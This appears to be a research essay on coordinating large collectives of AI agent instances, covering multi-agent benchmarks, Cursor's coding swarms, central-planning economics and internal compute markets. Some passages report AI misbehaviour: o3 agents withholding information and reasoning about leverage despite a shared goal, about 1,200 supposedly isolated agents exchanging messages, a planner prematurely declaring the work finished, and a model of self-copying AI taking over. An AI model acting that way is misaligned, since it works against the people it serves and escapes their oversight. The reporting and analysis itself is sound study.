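A team has a clearer advantage when there is too much information for one agent to read. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this case by dividing data equally among 2 to 100 agents and asking all of them for the same final answer. The agents could send direct messages, broadcast to everyone or use shared files. The experiment had 1,620 runs, covering 30 tasks, six team sizes, three ways of communicating and three openly available models.

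The tasks need different patterns of communication:

- In *aggregation* tasks, each agent works on its own data and reports a short result. To find the largest number, for example, each agent reports the largest it has.
- In *neighbour* tasks, each agent mainly needs information from the agents next to it. To calculate a running total, an agent adds its own numbers to the total it gets from the agent before it.
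- In *global shuffle* tasks, information from any agent may affect any part of the answer. When agents sort a list, for example, a number that one of them holds could belong anywhere in it.

The most successful model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had these success rates:

| Task type | 2 agents | 10 agents | 20 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | 85.0% | 68.7% | 65.7% | 40.6% |
| Neighbour | 61.7% | 28.3% | 29.5% | 14.3% |
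| Global shuffle | 36.2% | 10.0% | 5.7% | 0.0% |

These figures exaggerate the effect of adding agents, because the amount of data grew with the team. A hundred agents had 50 times as much data to deal with as two agents did. To separate the two effects, the researchers also gave all the data to one agent. The results for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, show how much difference this makes:

| Task type and amount of data | One agent with everything | Team with divided data | Share of success lost by dividing |
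|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation, data for 2 agents | 96.7% | 82.0% | 15% |
| Aggregation, data for 100 agents | 20.0% | 10.0% | 50% |
| Global shuffle, data for 2 agents | 80.0% | 41.0% | 49% |
| Global shuffle, data for 100 agents | 10.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

On aggregation tasks, the success rate of an agent working alone fell from 96.7% to 20% as the amount of data grew, so most of the decline came from the extra data. Dividing the data among agents lowered success further, and the relative loss was much greater in large teams.

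The agents often organised themselves in a suitable way. When they had to find the largest number, almost all of them sent their results to the same agent, which is close to the ideal arrangement. On global shuffle tasks, however, relying on one agent like this made the results worse because that agent received too much data, which is consistent with the theory of fan-in.

### Why did agents fail to combine what they had?

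Liu, Yang and colleagues concluded that the agents communicated well but reasoned badly about the information they received. Part of their evidence is a score that gives partial credit for partly correct answers. On aggregation tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 88% on this score, although only 62% of its answers were exactly right. On global shuffle tasks with at least 50 agents, no answer was exactly right, but the partial-credit score was 8–16%.

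The researchers also classified failures in about 300 runs, some of which had more than one kind:

- In 37% of the runs, an agent answered too early. One agent had heard from only 28 of the 100 agents when it answered 208, and the right answer was 114.
- In 30%, the agents disagreed. In one run, 100 agents gave 12 different answers, though 86 of them gave the same one.
- In 29%, agents had all the data but made a mistake in calculating the answer, such as submitting 619 when it should have been 620.

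The most common failure was therefore that agents answered before gathering enough data. Only the last kind of failure clearly shows agents failing to use complete data. An agent whose answer is off by one number has also combined most of the data correctly.

These failures seem fairly simple to fix. A checklist could stop agents from answering before every report has arrived, and ordinary software could do the arithmetic. Global shuffle tasks are also unusually demanding because every agent must produce the full answer. When a database sorts a very long list across many computers, each computer can keep one section of the result. If a million instances each had to write out the whole list, the work would grow with the square of their number, however well they reasoned.

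### Copies that keep information from each other

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested agents' willingness to help separately from their ability to do so, which Silo-Bench doesn't do. It used a simulated company with ten agents, all running the same model, and 100 pieces of information. Each agent always had two tasks that needed four pieces each. A public directory showed which agents had which pieces. An agent lost nothing by sharing, and the instructions told every agent to maximise the company's total revenue. If the agents always asked for what they needed, shared when asked and submitted finished work immediately, they would complete about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

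OpenAI's o3 completed only 34 tasks. It completed 194 when the system automatically answered its requests for information, which shows that it could do the work. When the system made all the requests and left the agents to answer them, they completed only 31 because they often withheld or delayed the information. About 39% of o3's recorded private thoughts contained language about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting its own tasks first, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. A model's written reasoning may not show why it acted as it did, but o3's behaviour is consistent with these thoughts.

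Copies given the same instruction may therefore not behave like the teams in Marschak's theory, whose members all pursue the same payoff. This doesn't contradict Dai, who assumed that the AIs were aligned, but it shows that copying a model and stating a goal are not enough to make that assumption true. The problem was not universal. When the system made the requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 99% as many tasks as perfect play would.

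Small changes also helped. A bonus for sharing, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled o3's output. Explicitly telling agents to ask, share and submit doubled GPT-5-mini's output. A developer could also have software forward information automatically, so that agents don't have to decide whether to share it.

Yadav and colleagues then doubled the number of agents to 20. The table shows the results for five of the eight models:

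| Model | Tasks with 10 agents | Share of perfect play | Tasks with 20 agents | Share of perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 79% | 293 | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 65% | 204 | 51% |
| o3-mini | 103 | 50% | 187 | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 | 41% | 82 | 20% |
| o3 | 34 | 17% | 73 | 18% |

Six of the eight models fell further short of perfect play in the larger team, but most by only a few percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 gained nothing from ten more agents, though its results varied widely between runs.

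The paper describes a much sharper decline, with "pipeline efficiency" falling from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini. But the ten-agent and 20-agent figures measure different things. The ten-agent figures are the share of tasks submitted once an agent had all the information for them. The 20-agent figures match the number of completed tasks divided by 400, which is roughly the output of perfect play.

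### Tokens per agent and the cost of a product

Choosing the wrong measure can also make a large team look efficient. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, including an online shop and a library system. They kept the model, instructions and set of roles the same. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents for most applications, and six for a cinema booking system. Wu and colleagues call this the empirical optimum.

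However, the total number of tokens kept rising as they added agents. Suppose one agent uses 100,000 tokens to build a shop, and eight agents use 400,000 to build the same shop. Tokens per agent have halved, but the shop now takes four times as many tokens in total. If quality is the same, a single agent is always the most token-efficient choice in this experiment. A larger team would be worthwhile only if it worked faster or built something better, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that tokens per agent do not directly measure either.

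In a separate comparison of quality and time, a coordinator assigned work to specialised agents and combined their results, an arrangement modelled on Brooks's proposal for a few specialists around one central figure. On five applications, the team completed 84% of the required features, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an existing multi-agent system. But the team used about four times as many tokens, so better organisation may explain only part of the difference. In a second comparison, the team completed 85.7%, while Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code completed 82.0% and took about a quarter less time.

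In programming, a single strong agent is therefore hard to beat. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) likewise reported that two models working together did worse than one alone. None of these results rules out gains on a project too large for one agent to finish in a reasonable time.

### From twenty equal agents to hundreds of workers

Cursor has tried such projects, changing how it organised its agents each time an arrangement failed. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the company first gave its agents equal status. They claimed tasks in a shared file, which each agent had to lock before editing so that no two could edit it at once. Agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it or changed the file without locking it. Even when the lock worked, 20 agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

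In Gunther's formula, 20 workers would produce the output of two or three if contention were about 30–47%. At that level, a million agents would do hardly more than the 20 did. Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected a change only if another agent had altered the file since it was read. This reduced the waiting, but the agents still chose small, safe tasks, and none took responsibility for the difficult ones.

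Cursor had more success when it separated planning from doing. It went through several designs, which Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes in more detail. In one, a single agent carried out a plan made at the start, but the whole system had to wait for its slowest worker. In the next, one agent planned, handed out tasks, reviewed code and merged changes, and it began to stop at random or declare the project finished too early. The final design divided these duties:

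1. A main planner is responsible for the whole project and creates tasks, but writes no code.
2. If part of the project is large enough, a planner hands it to a subplanner, which can do the same again.
3. Each worker completes one task in its own copy of the code, without contacting the other workers.
4. The worker sends its planner a report of what it did, what it found and any concerns.

With this design, hundreds of agents worked on a web browser at the same time. They ran for about a week without human help, wrote over a million lines of code and made up to about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) per hour. Lin also mentions "thousands" of agents, but most runs had several hundred at their peak, so this figure may include agents that worked at different times.

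Some of the remaining bottlenecks came from the workflow and disk access rather than the agents' ability to plan. Hundreds of workers had to wait for an "integrator" that checked and combined their work, so Cursor removed it. When the company required all the code to work before every commit, one small mistake could stop the project, and many agents would get in each other's way trying to fix it. Cursor therefore accepted a small, steady number of errors and recommends correcting them before release. Disk access also slowed the agents, because hundreds of them were compiling the same large program. In a later run, dividing the program into self-contained modules cut the waiting and made the system several times as fast.

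This is Cursor's account of its own product, built with models supplied by OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies see such work as a hint that AI will soon take on whole projects, so neither is impartial. Lin notes that the browser had flaws and was never meant for outside use. He also reports that token output grew in proportion to the number of agents, but that output includes duplicated and discarded work. Cursor did not report how much working software 10, 100 and 500 agents would have produced from the same instructions.

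Agents can also start working together without a designer planning it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged over 70,000 messages and files during an incident in July.

### A better-organised swarm

In July 2026, Cursor published a comparison between its earlier system and a new one, described in The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. Both systems had to build a version of the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, without access to the original code, the tests or the internet. After four hours, the new system passed 73–85% of the tests, depending on the models, while the old one passed 11–77%. The new system later passed all the tests with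 every combination of models.

The comparison is especially useful because Cursor ran both systems with the same model, Grok 4.5:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in two hours | 68,000 | about 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | about 70,000 | fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts over the most disputed file | 7,771 | 47 |

A merge conflict occurs when two agents change the same piece of code in incompatible ways. In the old system, 1,173 agents had conflicts over a single file. Both systems used the same model, so the difference in conflicts must come from how Cursor organised the agents. But the new system also made far fewer commits, so the totals don't show that a given commit was less likely to cause a conflict.

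Much of the old system's trouble came from planners making decisions without information about each other's. Two planners could design the same feature in different ways, and the old system ended up with three packages for handling SQL, the language of database queries. In the new system, planners record their decisions in shared documents, and the code that depends on a decision links to the relevant document. A neutral agent settles merge conflicts. The agents also maintain a short guide to earlier discoveries, which every agent receives when it starts.

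Cursor also replaced Git, the standard system for recording changes to code, because Git couldn't keep up. The Decoder gives the new system's speed as 1,000 commits per second. That figure can't describe the SQLite test, in which the new system made about 1,000 commits in two hours, but it shows how fast agents could eventually submit changes to a tool built for people.

Giving the routine work to a cheaper model cut the project's cost from $5,153, with Claude Opus 4.8 in every role, to $1,339, with Opus as planner and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 as worker. Planning accounted for two thirds of the lower figure. Kim and colleagues had found that strong subordinates mattered more than a strong lead in centralised teams. The two results may be compatible, because Composer 2.5 performs about as well on benchmarks as some leading models, whereas the weaker models in the earlier study were much less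 capable than the stronger ones.

Cursor suspects that the system can grow mainly because each agent needs only a small context, and less because agents work in parallel. A planner can work without the details of the code in its context, and a worker without the whole project. If this is right, dividing the work could help even on projects that a single agent would have time to finish.

### Would a million stronger instances do better?

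Better models may avoid many of the mistakes in these experiments. A careful agent would release a lock, wait for missing reports and share what it knows. Lin found that newer models were already better at following instructions and staying focused for long periods. The success rates in Silo-Bench are therefore weak evidence of what today's best models could do, and even weaker evidence of what their successors could do.

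Other problems arise even among capable agents. Two excellent planners can design the same feature differently if neither knows what the other has decided. Hundreds of workers still have to wait if one reviewer must check all their changes. Faster agents may make such queues longer because they submit more work in the same time. A stronger agent would still have to complete PlanCraft's steps in order, but it might find them so easy that a team would have nothing to add.

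Cursor's two systems also show that a poor result may reflect a poor arrangement of agents. If Cursor had stopped after its first attempt, its results would have suggested that 20 agents are hardly better than two. Researchers who test only a few arrangements can't rule out a much better one.

But a good result with a small team doesn't show that a very large one would work. The table uses Gunther's formula with no cost for keeping information consistent, and shows output as a multiple of one agent's:

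| Contention | 20 agents | 100 agents | 1,000,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01% | 19.96 | 99 | 9,901 |
| 0.1% | 19.6 | 91 | 999 |

No experiment described here could reliably distinguish 19.96 from 20. The study by Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks per combination on two of its benchmarks, and the typical uncertainty in a success rate was about 20 percentage points either way. Yet the contention that causes this small difference would leave a million agents with about 1% of the output they would have without it.

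The largest projects also suit agents unusually well because their goals are already spelled out. SQLite has a detailed manual, and web browsers have public standards. The programmer Willison, who had expected AI to build a full browser by 2029, called the existing browser tests the "cheat code" that would make it easier. A collective doing original research would often have to work out what counts as success, and its planners might not know how to divide the problem until they had partly solved it.

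A more informative experiment would give the same large project to teams of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents, all running the same strong model, and let each team use the best organisation its designers could find. It would compare the teams on time, total cost and quality. The largest team would still be only a hundredth the size of a collective of a million instances, but the experiment could show whether coordination overhead levels off or keeps rising as designers add more layers.

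## Can a central planner gather what every instance knows?

Cursor had its planners record their decisions in shared documents to avoid conflicting designs. A collective could go further and have every instance report everything it learns to one planner, which would decide for all of them. Economists argued for much of the twentieth century about whether a planner could run a whole country this way.

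### The socialist calculation debate

The economist Ludwig von Mises opened the debate in 1920 by arguing that if the state owns all the factories, machines and raw materials, nobody trades them, so they have no market prices. Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order* (2025) quotes an example in which a planner without such prices can't calculate whether sending steel to railways rather than hospitals adds or destroys value.

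In the 1930s, the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board could set the prices itself. It could start with any prices, then raise them for goods in short supply and lower them for goods in surplus until supply matched demand. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange wrote that a computer could now solve the equations in less than a second, and that this made the market look old-fashioned.

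In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) objected that no planner would have the right numbers to put into the equations. Experts might be able to assemble scientific knowledge in one place. But an economy also depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle or which ship is sailing half empty. These facts are scattered among many people and may soon be out of date.

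Hayek argued that sending statistics to a central board wouldn't solve the problem, because statistics lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may determine the right decision. The "man on the spot" therefore has to decide, but he also needs some information about the rest of the economy, which prices provide. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and tin users buy less, though few of them know about the mine.

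Hayek thought that even a single mind with all the facts would need something like prices. It would give each scarce resource a number showing how valuable it was elsewhere, and use those numbers to adjust its plans without rethinking the whole economy after every small change.

His argument and later additions to it contain four obstacles to central planning:

- The planner has to collect the facts while they are still true.
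- People can't put some of their knowledge into words.
- Even a planner with all the facts has to compute a plan.
- Some facts remain unknown until somebody tries something or makes an offer.

### The case that AI favours central control

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI able to do all human intellectual work would weaken Hayek's case against central planning. They argue that such AI would turn local knowledge into data that headquarters can use, and let headquarters process far more of it.

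Their model is about who should own things when contracts can't cover every situation. In a chain with two cafés, a manager who owns her café benefits from learning local tastes even if she leaves the chain, so she has more reason to learn them. But headquarters may make her effort more valuable by running both cafés together.

Let λ be the number of times more valuable her effort becomes when headquarters controls both cafés and not just hers. Let α be the value of her effort when she works alone, as a fraction of its value when she works with headquarters. Leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, her return on effort is proportional to

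- λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés
- 1/6 + α/2 if each manager owns her own.

Central ownership therefore gives her more reason to make an effort if λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters also has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership better. If α is 0.2, the condition holds when running the cafés together makes her effort more than 60% more valuable.

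The result changes if only the manager can know the local tastes. Headquarters then gains nothing from owning a café without her, and taking it from her only weakens her motivation. This is Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's version of Hayek's argument. They think AI undermines it because computers can increasingly use sales records, transcripts and sensors to learn things that only a person on the spot could know before.

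Headquarters must also be able to use what it learns. If it can process only K of N cafés, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 1,000 cafés and α at 0.2, λ has to exceed about 12 if headquarters can process 100 cafés, but only 1.2 if it can process all 1,000.

Much of the model is about motivation, which matters less in a collective of aligned instances. An instance that shares the collective's goal has the same reason to learn local tastes no matter who owns the café. But the limits on what headquarters can know and process still apply.

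The early evidence comes mainly from retailing. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to instruct shops when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The market share of the four largest US retailers rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.

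However, most of this evidence is about older information technology. A large market share also doesn't show who makes decisions inside a firm, because a big chain can give its store managers a lot of freedom. And Van Zandt and Radner noted that earlier research linked information technology to smaller firms.

AI could also spread headquarters' knowledge to local managers. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb points out that a franchise's headquarters often has unwritten skill in marketing and supply chains, while much of the local work follows a manual. With AI, a restaurant owner might forecast demand as well as a large chain. In a collective of copies, every instance already has the planner's general skills, so the planner's only possible advantage is knowing more about the situation.

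### Collecting the facts

Complete logs remove much of the first obstacle. In the Anthropic example used earlier, an instance writes 15,000 tokens in an hour. A million such instances would write 15 billion tokens, or about 60 gigabytes of text, which fits on an ordinary disk. At $4 per million tokens, having other instances read all of it once would cost $60,000, about a tenth of the $580,000 it costs to run the million instances for that hour. The planner could also look up the original record of any machine or customer instead of relying on statistics.

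But one planner with a context of a million tokens could read only 1/15,000 of each hour's logs. It could search the rest, but it would have to know what to look for. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* retells the economist Israel Kirzner's story of a mother who pays five dollars for a toy to calm her teething child. The toy turns out to be marbles in a plastic container, which she could have made from things in her kitchen for less than a dollar. She had all the facts she needed but hadn't thought of combining them. Similarly, one instance's log may contain the solution to another's problem without anyone noticing.

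Instances also produce new local knowledge as they work. Upadhyaya compares an AI agent working on a company's code to Hayek's "man on the spot" because it learns things about the code that general training could not have taught it. A larger collective therefore has more knowledge to gather, as well as more capacity to gather it.

Whether knowledge gets harder to gather as a collective grows depends on whether each fact can be understood on its own. Suppose one instance in every hundred reads the logs of the others. Each reader then has about 1.5 million tokens to read per hour, whether the collective has a thousand members or a million. The readers can keep up if the facts are separate, because their number grows in proportion to the logs. But if any fact may affect the meaning of any other, the readers fall behind, because the number of possible connections grows with the square of the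 collective's size.

Marginal Revolution similarly argues that greater computing power doesn't make it easier to plan a whole economy, because it also makes the economy more complex. Each AI has to account for what the others will do, and the argument assumes that none will be far enough ahead to predict the rest. Instances in one collective can publish their plans, so they have to guess less about each other, but they still have to guess about rivals, customers and suppliers, whose plans won't appear in the logs.

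### Skills that people can't explain

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and called this unspoken knowledge tacit. Cosmos Institute gives the example of a bank manager who senses something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. She is responding to his posture, his way of speaking and his behavior at earlier meetings, but couldn't list everything she noticed.

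Polanyi also thought that theory alone couldn't teach someone to drive, and there are now capable self-driving cars. *AI won't fix central planning* argues that driving is an easier case because it depends mostly on seeing and moving, while the bank manager has to interpret someone's intentions. It adds that a system learning from her work would get only the data somebody chose to record, perhaps the conversation and the outcome of the loan but not the handshake. The second objection is stronger, because a better model still can't recover information that nobody recorded.

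Unlike the bank manager, an instance can pass on its experience without putting it into words. Even if the instance can't explain how it recognises a risky loan, a copy that receives its whole context can make the same judgement.

Copying a loan officer makes its tacit knowledge easy to move, but the planner still can't combine every officer's knowledge this way. If each officer's context takes up 500,000 tokens, a planner with room for a million can load only two. With a thousand borrowers, it would have to read summaries, which may omit the detail that made an officer suspicious. The planner would often do better to let each officer decide, or to copy the officer and ask the copy.

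### Computing a plan

Shalizi's *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) examines how long it would take to compute a plan for the Soviet economy, assuming the planners had all the facts. Shalizi, a statistician, considered linear programming, which the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed for planning production. It finds the most valuable combination of goods that the available resources can produce. The best general guarantee puts the number of steps in proportion to

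(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε).

Here n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of constraints and ε is the acceptable error. If m grows in proportion to n, the work grows as n^3.5. Accepting a rougher plan reduces the work only slightly, because the work depends on ε only through its logarithm.

In 2012, a desktop computer could solve a problem with 12 or 13 million quantities in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed one second. The Soviet Union had about 12 million different products in 1983. But a coat in Smolensk doesn't help someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same product in different places as different goods. With 1,000 places, the plan has 12 billion quantities, 1,000 times as many. The work grows by a factor of 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion, so the one second becomes roughly a thousand years.

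Letting the planners compute only prices, as Lange's side of the debate proposed, doesn't avoid the problem. Shalizi notes that, as far as anyone knows, finding the best prices is as hard as finding the best plan.

Faster computers will help. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that the compute used to train leading AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If the planners' computing power grew fourfold a year, it would increase 30-billion-fold in about 17 years. But much of the growth in training compute comes from using more chips. Shalizi notes in a follow-up, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), that many processors can easily speed up a linear programme only if it has a special structure. He calls the difficulties "about scale, not principle", and expects planning to become possible in larger areas as computing power grows.

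A plan for a million instances could be much simpler than one for the Soviet Union. If the planner only decides how much time each instance spends on each of ten tasks, it has ten million quantities to set, which a desktop computer could handle in 2012. But if it must also set a quantity for each pair of instances, such as how much information they exchange, it has about 500 billion. On Shalizi's one-second assumption, computing that plan would take about 470 million years.

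Planning can also take a larger share of a collective's compute as the collective grows. Suppose the number of quantities rises in proportion to the number of instances. A collective ten times as large would then have ten times the compute but about 3,000 times as much planning work. If planning took 0.001% of the compute at first, it would take about 0.3% after the collective grew tenfold and all of it after the collective grew a hundredfold.

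These figures come from an upper bound, and real problems may be easier. If the Soviet problem split into 1,000 unconnected parts, a computer could solve them one after another in 1,000 seconds. Shalizi doubts that an economy would split this way, since every kind of production needs labour, which is limited. Tasks in a collective similarly compete for the same chips. A planner can ignore some of the connections, but each part of the plan then resembles a separate firm, and the parts may not fit together.

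Linear programming also assumes that doubling output takes exactly twice the resources. That isn't true of a flight, which costs almost as much half empty as full. No general method can solve large problems of this kind quickly, so a collective may have to rely on plans that are good but not optimal. Human firms do too, and a collective would at least avoid the problem of people lying to the planners about what they can produce, which Shalizi says mathematics can't fix.

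### Facts that nobody knows yet

Complete logs can't contain the result of an experiment that nobody has run. In his 1968 lecture *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, Hayek described competition as a way to discover facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused. The economist Acemoglu (2023) similarly interprets Hayek's 1945 essay to mean that markets can produce new information as well as process what already exists.

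According to Cosmos Institute, Sony's surveys consistently found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched one anyway, the Walkman, in 1979, against the objections of the rest of the company. A planner with access to every survey might well have cancelled the project.

A central planner can also order experiments. It could sell a new product in one city, record the results and make sure no other instance repeats a failed test. It would still have to wait for customers to try the product. It may also refuse to test ideas it wrongly expects to fail, and if all the instances are copies, the others may reject the same ideas. Giving some instances a small budget to spend without approval would help only if their information or methods led them to different ideas.

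Mises's problem with prices is harder to solve by experiment when a collective controls most of an economy. A firm can measure its success by its profit because it buys and sells at prices that other people's choices help to set. Shalizi points out that a planner for the whole economy has no such measure and must decide for itself how many towels a nappy is worth. Aligned instances could honestly report how much steel each project needs, but not how much people value a railway compared with a hospital. A collective that buys steel on the open market can use the market price in its plans, but if it took over every steelworks and every steel user, it would have to find another way to learn what steel was worth.

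## Should commands or prices allocate work, and where does the organisation end?

A collective has to decide which instances work on what, and how much compute each task gets. A central scheduler, which could be an instance or an ordinary program, can give orders, or instances can bid for tasks and resources in an *internal market*. Human firms mostly give orders. A cleaning contractor, for example, may win its contracts on the open market, but it still assigns floors to its janitors instead of auctioning them. Gwern Branwen, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, points out that technology companies solve ever larger planning problems, such as where to send drivers, and show little sign of running themselves more like markets.

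### Bidding for tasks

The computer scientist Reid Smith described an early way to allocate work by bids in *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980). He designed it for networks of computers in which no machine has an overview of all the others:

1. A machine with a task to hand out announces it, stating which machines are eligible, what a bid should contain and when bidding closes.
2. Machines with spare capacity compare the announcements they have received and bid for a task that suits them.
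3. The machine that made the announcement, called the manager, chooses a bidder.
4. The winner does the work and reports the result. It can also split the task and announce the parts, becoming a manager itself.

The bids contain no money. They state what a machine can offer, such as a sensor in the right place.

A scheduler can do at least as well as bidding if it has the information each machine would have put in its bid. This is easy with fresh copies of one model, because they all have the same skills and any idle one will do. Bids become useful once the copies' contexts differ. For example, an instance that has already read an engine's plans can fix a fault in the engine with less reading than one that hasn't. The scheduler could use a directory of which instances have read what, but only if the instances keep it up to date.

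Bidding also takes up reading time. In a collective of a million agents, announcing every task to everyone would overwhelm the readers, just as sending every message to everyone would. A manager could announce each task to just ten likely candidates, but it would then have to know which agents to ask, and that is much of what a scheduler needs to know.

### An auction for compute

Suppose a collective has six blocks of computing time to divide among three tasks. The table shows how much each additional block would be worth to the collective.

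| Task | First block | Second block | Third block | Blocks won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a fault | 100 | 80 | 60 | 3 |
| Designing a product | 70 | 30 | 10 | 1 |
| Studying customers | 50 | 40 | 10 | 2 |

If each task's agent bids these values, the six highest bids win, and the blocks are worth 400 in total. Giving every task two blocks would yield only 370. Under a common rule, winners pay the highest losing bid, here 30, for each block.

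A scheduler that knew all nine values would divide the blocks in the same way. The price mainly helps instances that don't know them. An instance considering a fourth task worth 25 per block can see from the price that it shouldn't start, and one that could save a block by doing extra work worth 20 can see that it should. Neither has to be selfish or know about the fault or the customers, because the price shows how scarce compute is. The scheduler could also calculate this price and publish it without holding an auction, so a collective can use prices and orders together.

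Prices work less well when resources are useful only in combination. Suppose two blocks are left. One task needs both and would be worth 100, while another needs only one and would be worth 60. The first task should get both. But it is worth running only if the price per block is 50 or less, and at that price the second is worth running too, so the two tasks would need three blocks. No single price per block gives the right result. Agents could bid for packages instead, but 30 different machines can form more than a billion packages. Interdependent work creates many such cases, since half a design may be worth nothing.

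Some markets also have too few bidders to be informative. If only one instance understands the payment system, there is nothing to compare its bid with. Copying it adds bidders, but they will probably all submit the same bid.

The auction also becomes less reliable if agents care only about their own tasks. If the agent fixing the fault bids honestly, it gets blocks worth 240 and pays 90, a gain of 150. If it hides its need for a third block, that block goes to the design task and the highest losing bid falls to 10. The agent then gets blocks worth 180 for 20, a gain of 160. The collective loses 30, because the third block was worth 60 to the repair but is worth only 30 to the design task. A developer could cause this problem by scoring each agent on its own task rather than on the collective's results.

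### Setting a price or setting a total

The auction fixes the total amount of compute and lets bids determine who gets it. A planner could instead fix the price and let instances buy as much as they want. The economist Martin Weitzman compared these approaches in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), for a planner who is unsure what production will cost. If the planner orders a fixed quantity, output stays the same even when production costs more or less than expected. If the planner fixes the price, producers can adjust output to their actual costs, but they may adjust it too much.

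In a simple version, the average advantage of fixing the price is

σ²(c − b)/(2c²).

Here σ² is the variance of the unexpected change in the cost of one more unit, c is how quickly that cost rises as output grows, and b is how quickly the benefit of one more unit falls. Fixing the price is better than fixing the quantity when c is larger than b, and worse when c is smaller.

For example, a planner wants instances to test software. The cost of another hour of testing turns out 10 higher or 10 lower than expected, with equal probability, so σ² is 100. If c is 1 and the planner fixes a price, instances do 10 hours less or 10 hours more than planned. If the benefit of another hour hardly changes over that range (b = 0.2), this flexibility gains 40 on average. If the benefit falls steeply (b = 5), it loses 200 on average.

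When a data centre has a fixed power supply, running a few instances too many could shut down the whole site. The planner should therefore cap the total number of instances, but can still use an auction to share them out.

Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities matters only while the planner lacks information. Aligned instances would report their costs honestly, so a planner that could collect the reports in time could set either the right price or the right quantity and get the same result. If costs change too fast for that, copying makes prices riskier because copies can all make the same error. Suppose a million instances respond to a price and each uses an hour too much or too little. The total would typically be off by about 1,000 hours if their errors were independent, but by a million hours if they all made the same error.

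### How AI agents behave in markets

Most experiments with AI agents in markets give each agent its own profit to pursue. They therefore show what could go wrong in an internal market whose members have different goals, but are much weaker evidence about copies that share one. Hadfield and Koh (2025) review several in *An Economy of AI Agents*. In repeated price-setting games, independent AI agents learned to keep prices above the competitive level. German petrol stations, which began using pricing algorithms in 2017, provide real-world evidence of the same effect. One explanation is that the algorithms explore too little. An agent that once did badly after trading aggressively, perhaps by chance, may never try it again.

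Zhu and colleagues (2025) found large differences in how well AI agents bargained, so a task might lose resources because a weaker model bargains for it. Copies of one model would bargain equally well. Haupt and colleagues (2022) found that agents cooperated better when they could write formal contracts. But contracts rarely cover everything, and Hadfield and Koh note that people fill the gaps with shared norms and the prospect of future dealings. Agents might need records or some form of money to fill these gaps.

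Rewarding successful agents with more resources also risks favouring those that copy themselves too readily. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which AI can produce either goods for people or more copies of itself. If the market can't reliably distinguish machines that copy themselves too readily from those that work properly, the first kind takes over, and eventually AI produces only more AI and nothing for people.

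Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, are more optimistic about bidding. They imagine an "orchestrator" that sends tasks to specialised agents through bids, reputation or matching, and checks only the results. They think it might manage millions of agents because each new agent has to connect only to a shared protocol and not to every other agent. The cost of checking a task that involves k agents is, with the constants left out,

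k^γ + q × k².

The first term covers checks that apply to each agent separately, and γ is below 1 if many tasks can reuse the same tests. The second covers checks that agents' work fits together, and q is the share of agents whose work has to be consistent. If γ is 0.5 and q is 1%, the two terms are about 3 and 1 with ten agents. With 100 agents, they are 10 and 100. Even a little interdependence therefore greatly increases the checking needed when a task is spread across many agents, and Klein and Wieczorek expect their design to fail for safety-critical control systems and core financial ledgers.

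### Selective intervention

If bids can coordinate separate units, it is less obvious why the units should belong to one organisation. Williamson raised the opposite puzzle in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), asking why one large firm can't do everything that separate firms do. Suppose a large firm buys a small one, lets the small firm's managers carry on as before, and intervenes only when this would do more good than harm. The combined firm should never do worse than the two separate firms, and should sometimes do better. By repeating such purchases, one firm could take over the whole economy without losing efficiency. Williamson called this policy *selective intervention* and asked why it doesn't work.

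He answered that neither side can be trusted to keep to it. A manager who owned her factory had good reason to maintain the machines. Once she is paid a share of the division's profit instead, she may neglect them, because somebody else will bear the cost later. Headquarters controls the accounts and can shift costs onto her division to reduce her pay. It may also interfere when it shouldn't. If the firm gives her a fixed salary to avoid these disputes, she has less reason to work hard.

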